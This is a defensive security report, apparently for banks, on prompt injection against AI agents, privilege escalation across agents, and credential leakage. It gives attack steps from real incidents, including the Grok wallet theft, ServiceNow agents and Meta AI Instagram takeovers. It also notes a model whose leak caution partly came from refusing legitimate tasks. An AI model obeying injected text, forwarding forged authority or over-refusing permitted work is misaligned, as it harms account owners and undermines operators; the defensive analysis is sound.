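Some outside text has to reach the model, because an agent can't pay an invoice without reading it. An input filter checks this text first and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. The simplest filters search for known phrases. They catch careless attacks, but Sewani points out that the same phrases appear in articles explaining prompt injection, so these filters also flag harmless writing.

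More advanced filters use a model trained to recognize injections. Ma and colleagues tested four of them on simulated banking, workplace chat and travel tasks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI score each sentence, and the test setup deleted any they flagged. DataFilter reads the user's request together with the data and returns the data without any injected instructions.

The researchers first used a fixed attack from an existing benchmark. They then had another language model rewrite the attack over six rounds, using only the number of successes as feedback. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The table gives attack success rates for three of the filters across 389 cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

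| Filter | Fixed attack | Rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without a defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases, so the filters helped. But a bank that had tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that it stopped every attack. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and other models were more resistant. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model, rewritten attacks got past PIGuard in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of banking cases.

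PIGuard also deleted content that the agent needed, so with no attack under way, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed only 54.4% of users' tasks with the filter, compared with 89.5% without it. A bank could have the filter flag documents for an employee to check instead of deleting sentences, but the employee would then have to read the false alarms too.

In one banking case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill into which an attacker had inserted text. PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack, leaving nothing for the agent to act on. The rewritten attack looked like part of the bill, listing a small fee and an account to pay it to, and contained nothing that read as an explicit instruction. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

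Human testers have found the same method by hand. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), they added the attacker's request to the bottom of a plain invoice. This worked against all four models they targeted on one pairing of a banking task and an attack goal. It also worked against Claude Opus 4.7 in cases where more elaborate attacks that claimed authority often failed. The paper warns against drawing a general explanation from these few examples.

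An attacker may not need to change which tool the agent uses. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction changes the total, so the agent pays the right person the wrong amount. In an example from *CoDeL* (2026), a notice of a rent increase contains a genuine request to update a standing order. The attacker leaves that request intact and adds a plausible reason for a separate payment of €50. Both actions would look normal to a detector that treats the notice as trusted and checks each step. To catch either attack, the bank needs to know the real cost of the dinner or the amount the tenant owes, and neither figure is in the text the detector examines.

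How the user phrases a request matters too. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases based on four tasks, so it is only a rough estimate. It makes sense, though, that an agent told to follow a document is easier to mislead through that document. A bank could have its assistant ask the customer which action she wants before opening the file.

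Some detectors, called probes, examine a model's internal activity instead of the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a test of what a probe reacts to, which a bank could apply to any filter it is considering. The test uses four versions of a document at the same point in the same task: one with a formatted attack, one with a harmless instruction in the same formatting, one with the attacker's request in plain text, and one with nothing added. A detector that flags the harmless instruction is reacting to the formatting. If it flags the document with nothing added, it is reacting to the point in the conversation. A vendor's detection rate wouldn't reveal either fault if it was measured only on formatted attacks.

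Filters can still make an attacker's work harder. When Ma and colleagues gave the rewriting model PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, the model's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute the drop largely to the model writing text that passed the filter but was worse at steering the agent. A different attacker might use this feedback better, so a bank shouldn't count on a similar drop when deciding which fields the agent may read.

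## Tracing how an agent is made to grant access or move money

The reviewer now has a list of what the agent can do and a list of who can write the text it reads. Surapani and colleagues treat these as two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A tool call should be allowed only if someone who holds the authority delegated it and the text that prompted the call came from someone entitled to prompt it. An ordinary access check covers only the first graph, so an attacker who can write text the agent reads may get through.

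The reviewer can trace an attack backwards from the tool call that would do harm. Three of the example agent's tools make changes: one adds a payee, one changes a contact email and one issues a refund. For each tool, the reviewer works out which outside text could lead the model to call it, whose authority the call would use, and whether ordinary software would block the call. The known cases follow four routes.

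| Route | Missing check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses authority the requester lacks | Whether the requester may do this to this account | Real harm, in both incidents described below |
| The attacker first enlarges the agent's permissions | Whether someone responsible for the agent approved the new power | One real theft, in which this step is disputed |
| A weaker agent passes a request to a stronger one | Whether the request goes back to a person entitled to make it | The same theft; otherwise demonstrations |
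| The agent changes a recovery detail, and the attacker then logs in normally | Whether the account's owner confirmed the change | Takeovers of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts |

One attack can use several routes. The two real incidents were a cryptocurrency theft and a series of Instagram takeovers, so neither involved taking money from a bank.

### Using authority the requester lacks

Because the example agent has more access than it needs, a customer can see someone else's transactions by giving it that person's customer number, unless the tool's code ties the number to the customer's own session.

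Vertical escalation can be just as simple. Suppose refunds above €200 need a supervisor's approval, but the bank has put this rule only in the developer's instructions. A customer asks for a €900 refund and says a supervisor approved it by phone. If the model treats this claim as true and calls the refund tool, the tool posts the €900 because its code contains no limit.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Better training might stop some crude attempts, but the model can't tell from the conversation alone whether a supervisor approved the refund, because a false claim can have the same wording as a true one. The refund tool's code therefore has to look for the approval in the bank's own records.

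Such checks wouldn't stop text in a stranger's payment reference from making the agent add a payee, so the bank also has to know that the customer wanted that payee. It could show the payee's name and account number on a screen that the model doesn't write, and wait for her to confirm. Confirming takes a few seconds, and she would probably reject a payee she has never heard of, but not one on an altered invoice that she believes is genuine.

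### The Bankr theft

Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions on plain-language commands, including public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, the chatbot built into X, has one of these wallets. On 4 May 2026, Bankr's agent, Bankrbot, sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

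CryptoSlate reported that the attacker posted a message to Grok containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok decoded it and published the plain version in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens. The attacker never needed the wallet's private key. The original post has disappeared, so CryptoSlate reconstructed these steps from other posts and the public record of the transfer.

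Bankrbot had authenticated the order correctly, since the reply came from Grok's account, but it had no authorization for the payment. Grok writes replies for members of the public, so a post from its account doesn't show that anyone entitled to spend the money wanted a payment. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI, the company behind Grok. It is therefore unclear whether any person could have given a valid order.

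Before the attack, a membership token had reportedly expanded what Grok's wallet could do. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, which activated the agent's full transfer powers. If so, an outsider could expand the powers of someone else's agent by sending it a token. CryptoSlate reports that the wallet already held the token, in which case the attacker merely chose a wallet that already had those powers.

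An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one language model from injecting prompts into another, but 0xDeployer said that a rewrite of the agent left out the block. A bank can guard against the same mistake by writing a test for each protection and refusing to release a new version that fails any of them.

Bankr has since restored its block on Grok in a stricter form. It also points account owners to optional controls, such as API keys with limited permissions and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on X replies. These do little for a wallet that nobody manages, so Grok's wallet presumably still depends on the block. But blocking Grok wouldn't stop an attack through another chatbot that posts in public. A spending cap or a list of approved recipients, enforced outside the model for every wallet, would limit the loss whichever account sent the order.

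The attacker returned about 80% of the funds, according to 0xDeployer. At BeInCrypto's price, the remaining 20% was worth about $35,000. The attacker had quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, so recovering the funds depended on the attacker's cooperation. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account of the return, saying the attacker offered the 80% only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details.

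### Enlarging the agent's permissions first

The example agent could have a similar weakness if the bank withheld some of its tools until a conversation needed them. Suppose each session starts with only the tools for reading transactions and issuing refunds, and a program called a loader adds others when the model requests them. A stranger's payment reference leads the model to request the payee tool. The loader supplies it, and on the next turn the model adds the stranger as a payee.

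The session had access to every tool the loader would supply on request, not just the two it seemed to have. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of how multi-agent systems handle identity and permissions, lists this among its threats, describing it as injected text that causes an agent to acquire permissions beyond its task, for example by requesting a broader scope. The session had no check outside the model on whether to grant the new permission. The loader could require the customer to tap "add a payee" in the app first, which is less convenient than asking for it in the chat.

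Permissions can also depend on facts about the customer's account. If premium customers could get refunds of up to €1,000 without review, and everyone else up to €100, a dishonest customer might pay €10 for a month's premium membership to get the higher limit, without using any text to mislead the model. As with the text fields, the reviewer should therefore list every membership, role and setting that increases what the agent may do, along with who can change it and at what cost.

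CryptoSlate recommends a separate review whenever a wallet gains new powers. A bank could do the same for its own agents fairly easily, since their permissions should change rarely. Reviewing every customer who upgrades a membership would be impractical, so the bank could instead keep those customers on the lower refund limit for the first few weeks.

### From a weaker agent to a stronger one

Suppose again that the example agent can call the bank's card agent. A stranger writes in a payment reference that the customer's card is no longer safe and asks for a new one to be sent to a different address. The example agent passes the request on. The card agent receives a short message from the bank's own assistant and orders the card. The payment reference never reaches the card agent, so a filter on the card agent would examine only the example agent's summary.

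The handoff between agents can also defeat the training that teaches models to rank a user's instructions above text from a tool. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how text that reached the first agent as a tool's output can reach the second as a user's request. Something similar can happen within a single agent when it stores a goal or schedules a task and reads the text back later. Reviewing the first agent's standing instructions won't reveal the problem because, as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out, an agent may forward a forged claim of authority even if nobody has changed them.

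An attacker can exploit an agent that lacks a sensitive tool by having it ask another agent to use that tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a household example, in which a search agent could not open a door but could ask the agent controlling its smart lock to do so. The attack worked both when the search agent was malicious and when an honest search agent retrieved material containing the attacker's text.

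AppOmni, a security firm, showed the same weakness in a commercial product. ServiceNow runs a platform that companies use for support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another. AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and as that user opened a ticket with an injection in its description.

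When the administrator used the first agent on that ticket, the platform assigned the injected request to the second agent. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which would have let an attacker continue the attack without the agent.

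By default, Now Assist agents run with the authority of the person who starts the conversation. This would be a good rule for a customer assistant, because it would stop customers from using the permissions of a service account. In Costello's test, however, it gave the injected request an administrator's authority. The confused deputy condition from Siu and colleagues wouldn't flag the copying, because the administrator was allowed to read one ticket and edit the other. To catch it, the bank would have to consider that the instruction came from the ticket.

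Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which confirmed that it was intended and clarified its documentation. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it was "expected behavior" under certain default settings. Agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each became discoverable once published. A company could therefore unintentionally create a path from a harmless agent to a powerful one.

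The attacks worked only when the tools ran without human approval. AppOmni advises companies to require approval for tools that change records or send email, and to keep agents in small teams that each handle one task. Administrators should also check a system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval as soon as one of them does. AppOmni describes no real victim and sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but customers can make these changes without buying anything.

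Approval works less well when an employee has to give it hundreds of times a day. A bank could require approval only for tool calls that move data from one customer's record to another's or change anyone's permissions. Such calls should be rare in routine ticket work.

An agent may also consult another agent run by an outsider. Unit 42 tested this in 2025 with two agents connected through Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents. One was a financial assistant that could show a user's portfolio and buy shares. It passed questions about market news to the other, a research assistant that the researchers had made malicious. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant a series of requests.

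In the first test, these requests looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. A user of an ordinary chat app would probably have seen only the news summary. The second test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, but the first test showed one way to find out.

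Unit 42 had not seen this attack outside its tests, and it does not blame the Agent2Agent standard. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, because one of them is then less likely to be malicious. Such control gives little protection to a bank that lets outsiders write to its agents, since neither agent in Costello's test was malicious.

The receiving agent needs a way to check who asked for the action. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes that software should be able to trace the authority for every step in a chain of agents cryptographically to a person's grant. At the example agent's bank, the app could create a signed record when a customer asks for a replacement card, and the card agent's software could refuse any order without that record. The signature has to depend on the customer's own action, because if the example agent's software signed every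 request the model passed on, the stranger's request would have a valid signature too.

Unit 42 recommends signed identities for agents to prevent one from impersonating another, but acknowledges that they don't help if an attacker has taken over a trusted agent. For trades and other sensitive actions, it advises asking the user for confirmation in a fixed part of the app or through a push notification, where the model can't influence what the user sees.

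*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent without a permission configures and launches a new agent that has it, so an agent with that permission may not need to exist already. This is possible only in systems that let agents create other agents. A bank that allows this should apply the same rule as for any other delegation, that the new agent gets no more authority than the agent that created it.

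### Changing a recovery detail

The example agent can change a customer's contact email. Suppose text in a payment reference leads it to replace her address with the attacker's. The attacker then requests a password reset on the bank's login page and receives the link, sets a new password and logs in as the customer. This gives the attacker everything her online account offers, including functions the agent never had. The agent's log shows only a routine change of email address, perhaps days earlier.

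Attackers used this route against Instagram accounts in spring 2026, without any hidden text. In March, Meta had announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker appears to connect from near the account owner's usual location and asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password.

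The request contained little for an input filter to flag, because a genuine owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might write the same thing. Meta attributes the failure to the software around the model. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in a separate code path left the email address unverified. The system should have rejected an address that didn't match the account, but it sent the reset link there.

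If that is right, nobody had to trick the model into breaking a rule. The case still matters to banks that automate account recovery, because a recovery assistant serves people who can't log in. The bank therefore can't restrict the assistant's tools to a logged-in customer, and whoever contacts it has only claimed to own the account. Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy doesn't fit this case either, because it assumes the system has authenticated the user.

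Meta reported 20,225 affected people in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) and said the breach began on 17 April, 44 days before it discovered the problem on 31 May. The abuse may have started earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026), Meta considers 20,225 an upper bound because some people who reset passwords may have been the real owners.

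The New York Times found a higher number in internal Meta documents, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, according to its report reprinted in The Star as *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The two counts probably measure different things. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), citing the same reporting, states that attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of the 34,000, close to Meta's own count. The rest may include accounts whose passwords the attackers reset without managing to log in.

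Reports conflict on whether multi-factor authentication (MFA) stopped the takeovers. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts without MFA. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said the same, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with MFA but had not taken them over. However, Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that the reverse engineer Jane Manchun Wong claimed to have had an account hijacked despite MFA, after Meta had declared the problem fixed.

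Wong's report doesn't establish how the attacker got in, so the attacker may have used a different method. MFA probably stopped most attempts, but Meta's count in the Nebraska letter can't confirm this because it includes only users who did not have MFA turned on. Any account taken over despite MFA would be missing from the figure.

The compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official, which briefly displayed pro-Iranian material. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta's notices give no figure for money lost. Meta warned in its *Instagram user notification* (2026) that attackers might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to an Instagram account.

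Meta turned off the tool and required affected users to prove their identity before logging in again. It cancelled the reset links already sent because an attacker could still have used them. A bank in the same position would also have to reverse the changes to contact details, or an attacker could request another link.

To prevent the attack at the example agent's bank, software outside the model should send reset links only to an address already on file, and should treat a new address as unconfirmed until the customer approves it through the old one or the bank's app. The bank could also notify the customer at her old address and phone number, then wait three days before sending a reset link to the new address, so that she has time to object. A customer who doesn't check her messages for a week would still lose the account.

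The hardest case is a customer who has lost access to both her phone and her email, since she can't confirm anything through either. The bank would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document shown at a branch, and she might wait days for access to her money. Letting the agent register a new phone and email address would be quicker, but an attacker could then replace both and receive the MFA codes.

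## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An attacker no longer needs the agent after taking over a customer's login by changing her contact email, or after stealing a credential that the agent uses. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore lists token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy. A bank can do more about theft than about injection, because it can keep most credentials where neither the model nor the agent's code can read them.

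### How one key leaks

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide a leak into five stages. Suppose the example agent's refund tool calls an outside payment processor and identifies the bank with an API key that never expires. The key could pass through the stages like this:

1. Introduction: a developer puts the key in an environment variable so that the refund tool's code can read it.
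2. Propagation: the processor rejects a refund, and the tool returns an error message containing the whole request, including the key. The agent's program adds the message to the model's context, as it does with every tool result, and saves it in the conversation history and a log.
3. Trigger: a customer asks why his refund failed, and the model quotes the error message in its reply.
4. Execution: the customer uses the key to send the processor requests of his own.
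5. Persistence: the key keeps working from his computer after the session ends, until the bank revokes it.

The customer at the third stage needs no special skill. Kenney and colleagues count ordinary model error, as well as prompt injection, as a trigger. They argue that good design can eliminate the first two stages, because a key that never enters the model's context or the agent's machine leaves no copies there. The last two stages need other measures, such as narrower permissions and shorter-lived keys.

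Common practice makes the first stage likely. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. Users also paste keys into chats. Agents also sometimes copy credentials during tasks that nobody has tampered with. In one group of tests in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a user asks an agent to email or upload a file that happens to contain a password. The password reaches the outside service, and a second copy stays in the local log of tool calls.

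### Why logs reach the model

Developers often print a program's values while testing it. In ordinary software the printed text appears on a screen or in a log file, but many agent frameworks capture everything a tool prints and add it to the model's context, because the model needs the tool's output to choose its next action. In these frameworks, a line that prints an access token for debugging also gives the token to the model.

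In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent a new ability. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace and searched the text and code for signs of unsafe credential handling. They then ran each of 3,156 candidates with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with an injection in outside content. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

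The paper reports credential leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The careless skills contained 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) exposed credentials through output, mostly from leftover debugging statements. The paper's abstract attributes 73.5% of all "vulnerabilities" to debug logging, but the share is 59% if the malicious skills' issues are included. Another 249 issues were credentials written directly into the code or documentation.

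A token in the context of a user's own agent has not yet reached an outsider, who would still have to extract it, for example through injection. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked when outside content contained an injection but leaked in at most one of three normal runs. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 89.6% of affected skills leak during normal execution. All the skills came from one marketplace, so the 3.1% figure may not apply to tools that a bank writes and reviews itself.

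Printed output leaks for the same reason in any framework that works this way. A bank can have each tool return only the fields the model needs and send diagnostic messages to a log that the agent can't read. Chen and colleagues also recommend removing recognizable credentials from tool output before it reaches the model. Such a filter would catch keys in familiar formats but could miss keys in unusual ones.

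A bank that finds a key in a log should revoke the key as well as delete it from the log. After developers removed exposed credentials from their skills, Chen and colleagues found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

### The investment advisory assistant

In May 2025, Unit 42 tested how attackers could extract credentials and other information from an investment assistant. Its researchers built the assistant with two open-source frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and tried nine attacks on each version. In both, an orchestration agent talked to the user and passed work to a news agent, which searched the web and read pages, and a stock agent, which managed portfolios using a database, a source of share prices and a tool that ran Python code.

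An ordinary user of the assistant could attempt the first eight attacks. The ninth required control of a web page that the assistant would read.

| Attack | Weakness | Unit 42's mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agents | The orchestration agent would describe its coworkers | Stricter instructions, content filter |
| Extract the agents' instructions | Agents would answer questions about them | Stricter instructions, content filter |
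| Extract tool definitions | Agents would answer questions about them | Stricter instructions, content filter |
| Reach a private web server | The page reader accepted internal addresses | Stricter instructions, content filter, checks on tool inputs |
| Read credential files | The code tool could open a folder shared with the host machine | Stricter instructions, content filter, tighter sandbox |
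| Obtain a cloud service token | The code tool could reach the metadata service | Stricter instructions, content filter, tighter sandbox |
| Copy the transaction table | The database tool was open to SQL injection | Stricter instructions, content filter, input checks, vulnerability scans |
| Read another user's transaction | The tool did not check who owned the record | Vulnerability scans |
| Send the conversation to an attacker | The page reader would open an address supplied by a hostile page | Stricter instructions, content filter |

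Two of the attacks stole credentials directly. One exploited the folder that developers often share between the host machine and the sandbox, the restricted environment where the code tool runs, so that the agent can exchange files. If the folder also contains a key file, the user can ask for code that finds and prints the key. The other attack used the same tool to request a service account's token from the metadata service, as the researchers later did on Vertex AI.

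For these two attacks, the sandbox matters most. Unit 42 recommends giving it temporary in-memory storage instead of broad host folders, blocking its access to metadata services and private addresses, removing unneeded system privileges, and limiting its computing resources. Unlike instructions or filters, these restrictions don't depend on recognizing a malicious request. The request to read another user's transaction contained only a normal transaction number, so a filter would have had little to detect. A scan may find that the ownership check is missing, but someone then has to add it.

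Because the attacks applied to both frameworks, Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from how developers designed and configured the assistant. It gave no success rates.

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) extended the work to five models and a seven-agent university information system. They ran 13 tests on each combination of model and framework, 130 in all. CrewAI's agents rejected 30.8% of the attacks and AutoGen's rejected 52.3%, so the framework may matter more than Unit 42's results suggested. AutoGen's agents may have rejected more because AutoGen passes the whole conversation to the next agent, which can make an attack easier to recognize. But each combination faced each test only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

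In their results table, the search for secret files and the request for a cloud token are each marked successful in five of ten combinations. These figures overstate theft, because an attempt counted as a success even if something outside the model blocked it. When asked to find a secret, Grok 2 on CrewAI invented one, and this was still marked as a success. It did run code to request a cloud token, and failed only because the test machine was not on Google Cloud. The models are now old, but the result supports Unit 42's advice to block the address rather than rely on the model to refuse.

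Attackers also steal credential files outside laboratories. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

### A table of tokens

An agent can also leak credentials it never uses if they are in data it can read. In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, researchers from the security firm Trend Micro simulated a software company whose support agent read tickets from a database and replied in comments that customers could see. The agent's service account could also read a table of login tokens and API keys in the same database.

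The researchers submitted a ticket containing an injection that resembled an internal procedure. The agent read every secret in the table and posted them in a comment on the ticket, where an attacker could have collected them through the normal support page.

The agent's database connection should have prevented it from writing anything. It used a ready-made MCP server that placed each query in a read-only transaction, a group of database commands that can't make changes. However, the server accepted several commands in one query, so a query could end the read-only transaction and start an ordinary one. The injection contained instructions to do this. Datadog, another security firm, had disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but a packaged copy of the server with more than 100,000 downloads remained in Docker's public library until early 2026. Docker removed it after TrendAI reported it in January.

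A bank should enforce read-only access through the database account's permissions, so that a flaw in the connecting software can't override it. But read-only access alone would not have protected the tokens, because the support agent had to reply to customers and could have put the tokens in an ordinary reply. Denying its account access to the token table would have prevented the leak, and the agent did not need that table to answer tickets. TrendAI doesn't say how often the attack worked.

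### Passwords on the wrong page

An agent sometimes has to submit a password, for example when an employee asks it to log in to a supplier's website. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would give fictional account details to fake pages. It counted a leak whenever an agent submitted any of those details to an unauthorized page.

When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model. When the agents were asked only to sort an inbox, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of the phishing cases, but it also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the legitimate cases, so much of its apparent caution was a failure to complete the task.

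Giving a model the official address and telling it to compare that with the page's address can help, and doing so reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate on login requests from 71.9% to 22.4%. But the models often overlooked unencrypted connections, where someone else on the network could read the password. When asked to log in over an unencrypted connection, Opus 4.8 submitted details in 90.6% of cases. These cases made up one-eighth of the phishing cases, so they account for about 11 points of its overall leak rate of 31.2%. Ordinary software can check both the address and the encryption before it releases a password, and it applies the same rule each time.

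### A broker that holds the secret

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a secret and makes requests for the agent. The example agent's model would call the refund tool with a charge number and an amount, and the tool would pass these values to the broker without a key. The broker would confirm that the request was for the payment processor, add the key, send the request and return the processor's answer to the tool. The error message from the earlier example couldn't expose the key, because the tool would never have had it.

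The broker has to run where the agent's code can't read the broker's memory or files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, puts it in a separate container beside each agent. An audit for that project had found credentials scattered across configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. With the broker, an attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through it but can't copy the credentials. The broker also limits the destination, size and rate of requests.

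A broker that forwards any request to an approved address still lets the attacker do anything the key allows there. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the agent only narrow actions, similar to Hardy's capabilities. For the example agent, one such action might be "refund this charge". Each permission works only in the session that received it, so an attacker can't reuse it in another. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype and present a plan for evaluating it, but they report no results.

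Kenney and colleagues tested a broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the environment where a customer's agent would run it. The code could name a connector, which pairs a stored credential with one web address, but it did not receive the credential.

All 16 checks gave the results specified in advance. The code completed an authenticated request to GitHub, although it held no key. A search of its 20 environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and the headers of its own request found no credential. Test sites that return whatever they receive showed that the broker had not sent them a key. Two unrelated services also received no key, and the code could not reach Google's or Amazon's metadata services.

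Without the GitHub request, the absence of keys elsewhere might have meant only that the broker wasn't supplying any. A second connector, to an economic data service, failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No key leaked, but tests with that connector are weaker evidence because nothing confirmed that the broker was adding a key.

Sixteen checks on one company's product can't show how often brokers fail. Kenney and colleagues describe their study as a functional check, not a certification. They did not test what happens when an approved site redirects a request to another address, when a token needs renewal, or when an attacker controls the approved site. They also did not try to mislead a model with injections, a test they consider the most valuable next step.

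A broker also keeps many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored and advised them to replace the affected ones. A bank might run separate brokers for refunds and customer records so that a break-in at one would not expose the keys for both.

A broker protects only the credentials it manages. It would not have helped in TrendAI's test, where the stolen tokens were stored in a table that the agent could read. An approved service that can create new keys could also expose them to the agent in its responses. The broker has to block requests for new keys or remove the keys from the responses.

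### Short-lived and client-bound tokens

Some credentials may leak despite these measures, so the bank should limit what a thief can do with one. If T is the time until a stolen credential stops working, r is the number of refunds the processor accepts per minute, and m is the largest refund allowed, the most a thief can take is

L = T × r × m.

Suppose the processor accepts 60 refunds a minute of up to €200 each. A stolen key that the bank revokes after a day could cost the bank €17,280,000 (1,440 minutes × 60 refunds × €200). A stolen token with ten minutes left could still cost it €120,000. If the token permitted only one refund of €45, the bank could lose at most €45, however long the token lasted. The bank should therefore limit what each token permits as well as how long it lasts.

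*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad and narrow credentials in a local experiment. It replayed the same requests, taken from models exposed to an attack, under each arrangement, so that only the credentials differed. With broad credentials, 1,649 requests outside the agent's task went through, while none did under any of three narrower arrangements. This result follows partly from the design, because a service that enforces a limit correctly will reject anything beyond it. The experiment did not test whether requests within the limit were what the user wanted.

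With short lifetimes, a long job may need many renewals, and the credential that obtains each new token becomes a more valuable target than the tokens themselves. The bank can keep that credential in the broker and give each session only a short-lived token. *Agent Authenticator* describes an existing standard for exchanging one token for another, which lets the new token name both the customer and the agent acting for her, so the log will show that an agent made the request.

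A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time may keep accepting the token after it has been revoked. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol in which the issuer notifies subscribed services as soon as it revokes a token or detects an unusual session. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, requires revocation to take effect immediately for every tool call. Both depend on the receiving service's cooperation, which a bank may not get from an outside supplier.

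A bank can also bind a token to one client, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Google does this with certificates for its Agent Identity tokens. A more general method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the issuer ties the token to the public one. For each request, the client signs a short statement with the private key. The statement contains the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks both the token and the signature, so someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. The unique identifier lets the service reject a signed statement that has already been used.

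*AI Identity* argues that binding tokens to a private key matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens usually last longer and pass through more tools and other agents. But if the private key is in a file beside the token, a thief can take both. The bank can keep the key in the broker or in hardware that won't export it, although an attacker who controls the agent may still be able to get requests signed. Binding also works only with services that support it, so the broker matters most for those that don't. *OpenPort Protocol* keeps plain bearer tokens in its basic version for simplicity, and some payment processors may accept only a permanent API key.

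### Misuse without theft

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding their broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Indirect injection fell only to 12, and a connector with excessive permissions fell from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements. The last two fell less because an agent that holds no secret can still ask the broker to do something harmful that the key permits.

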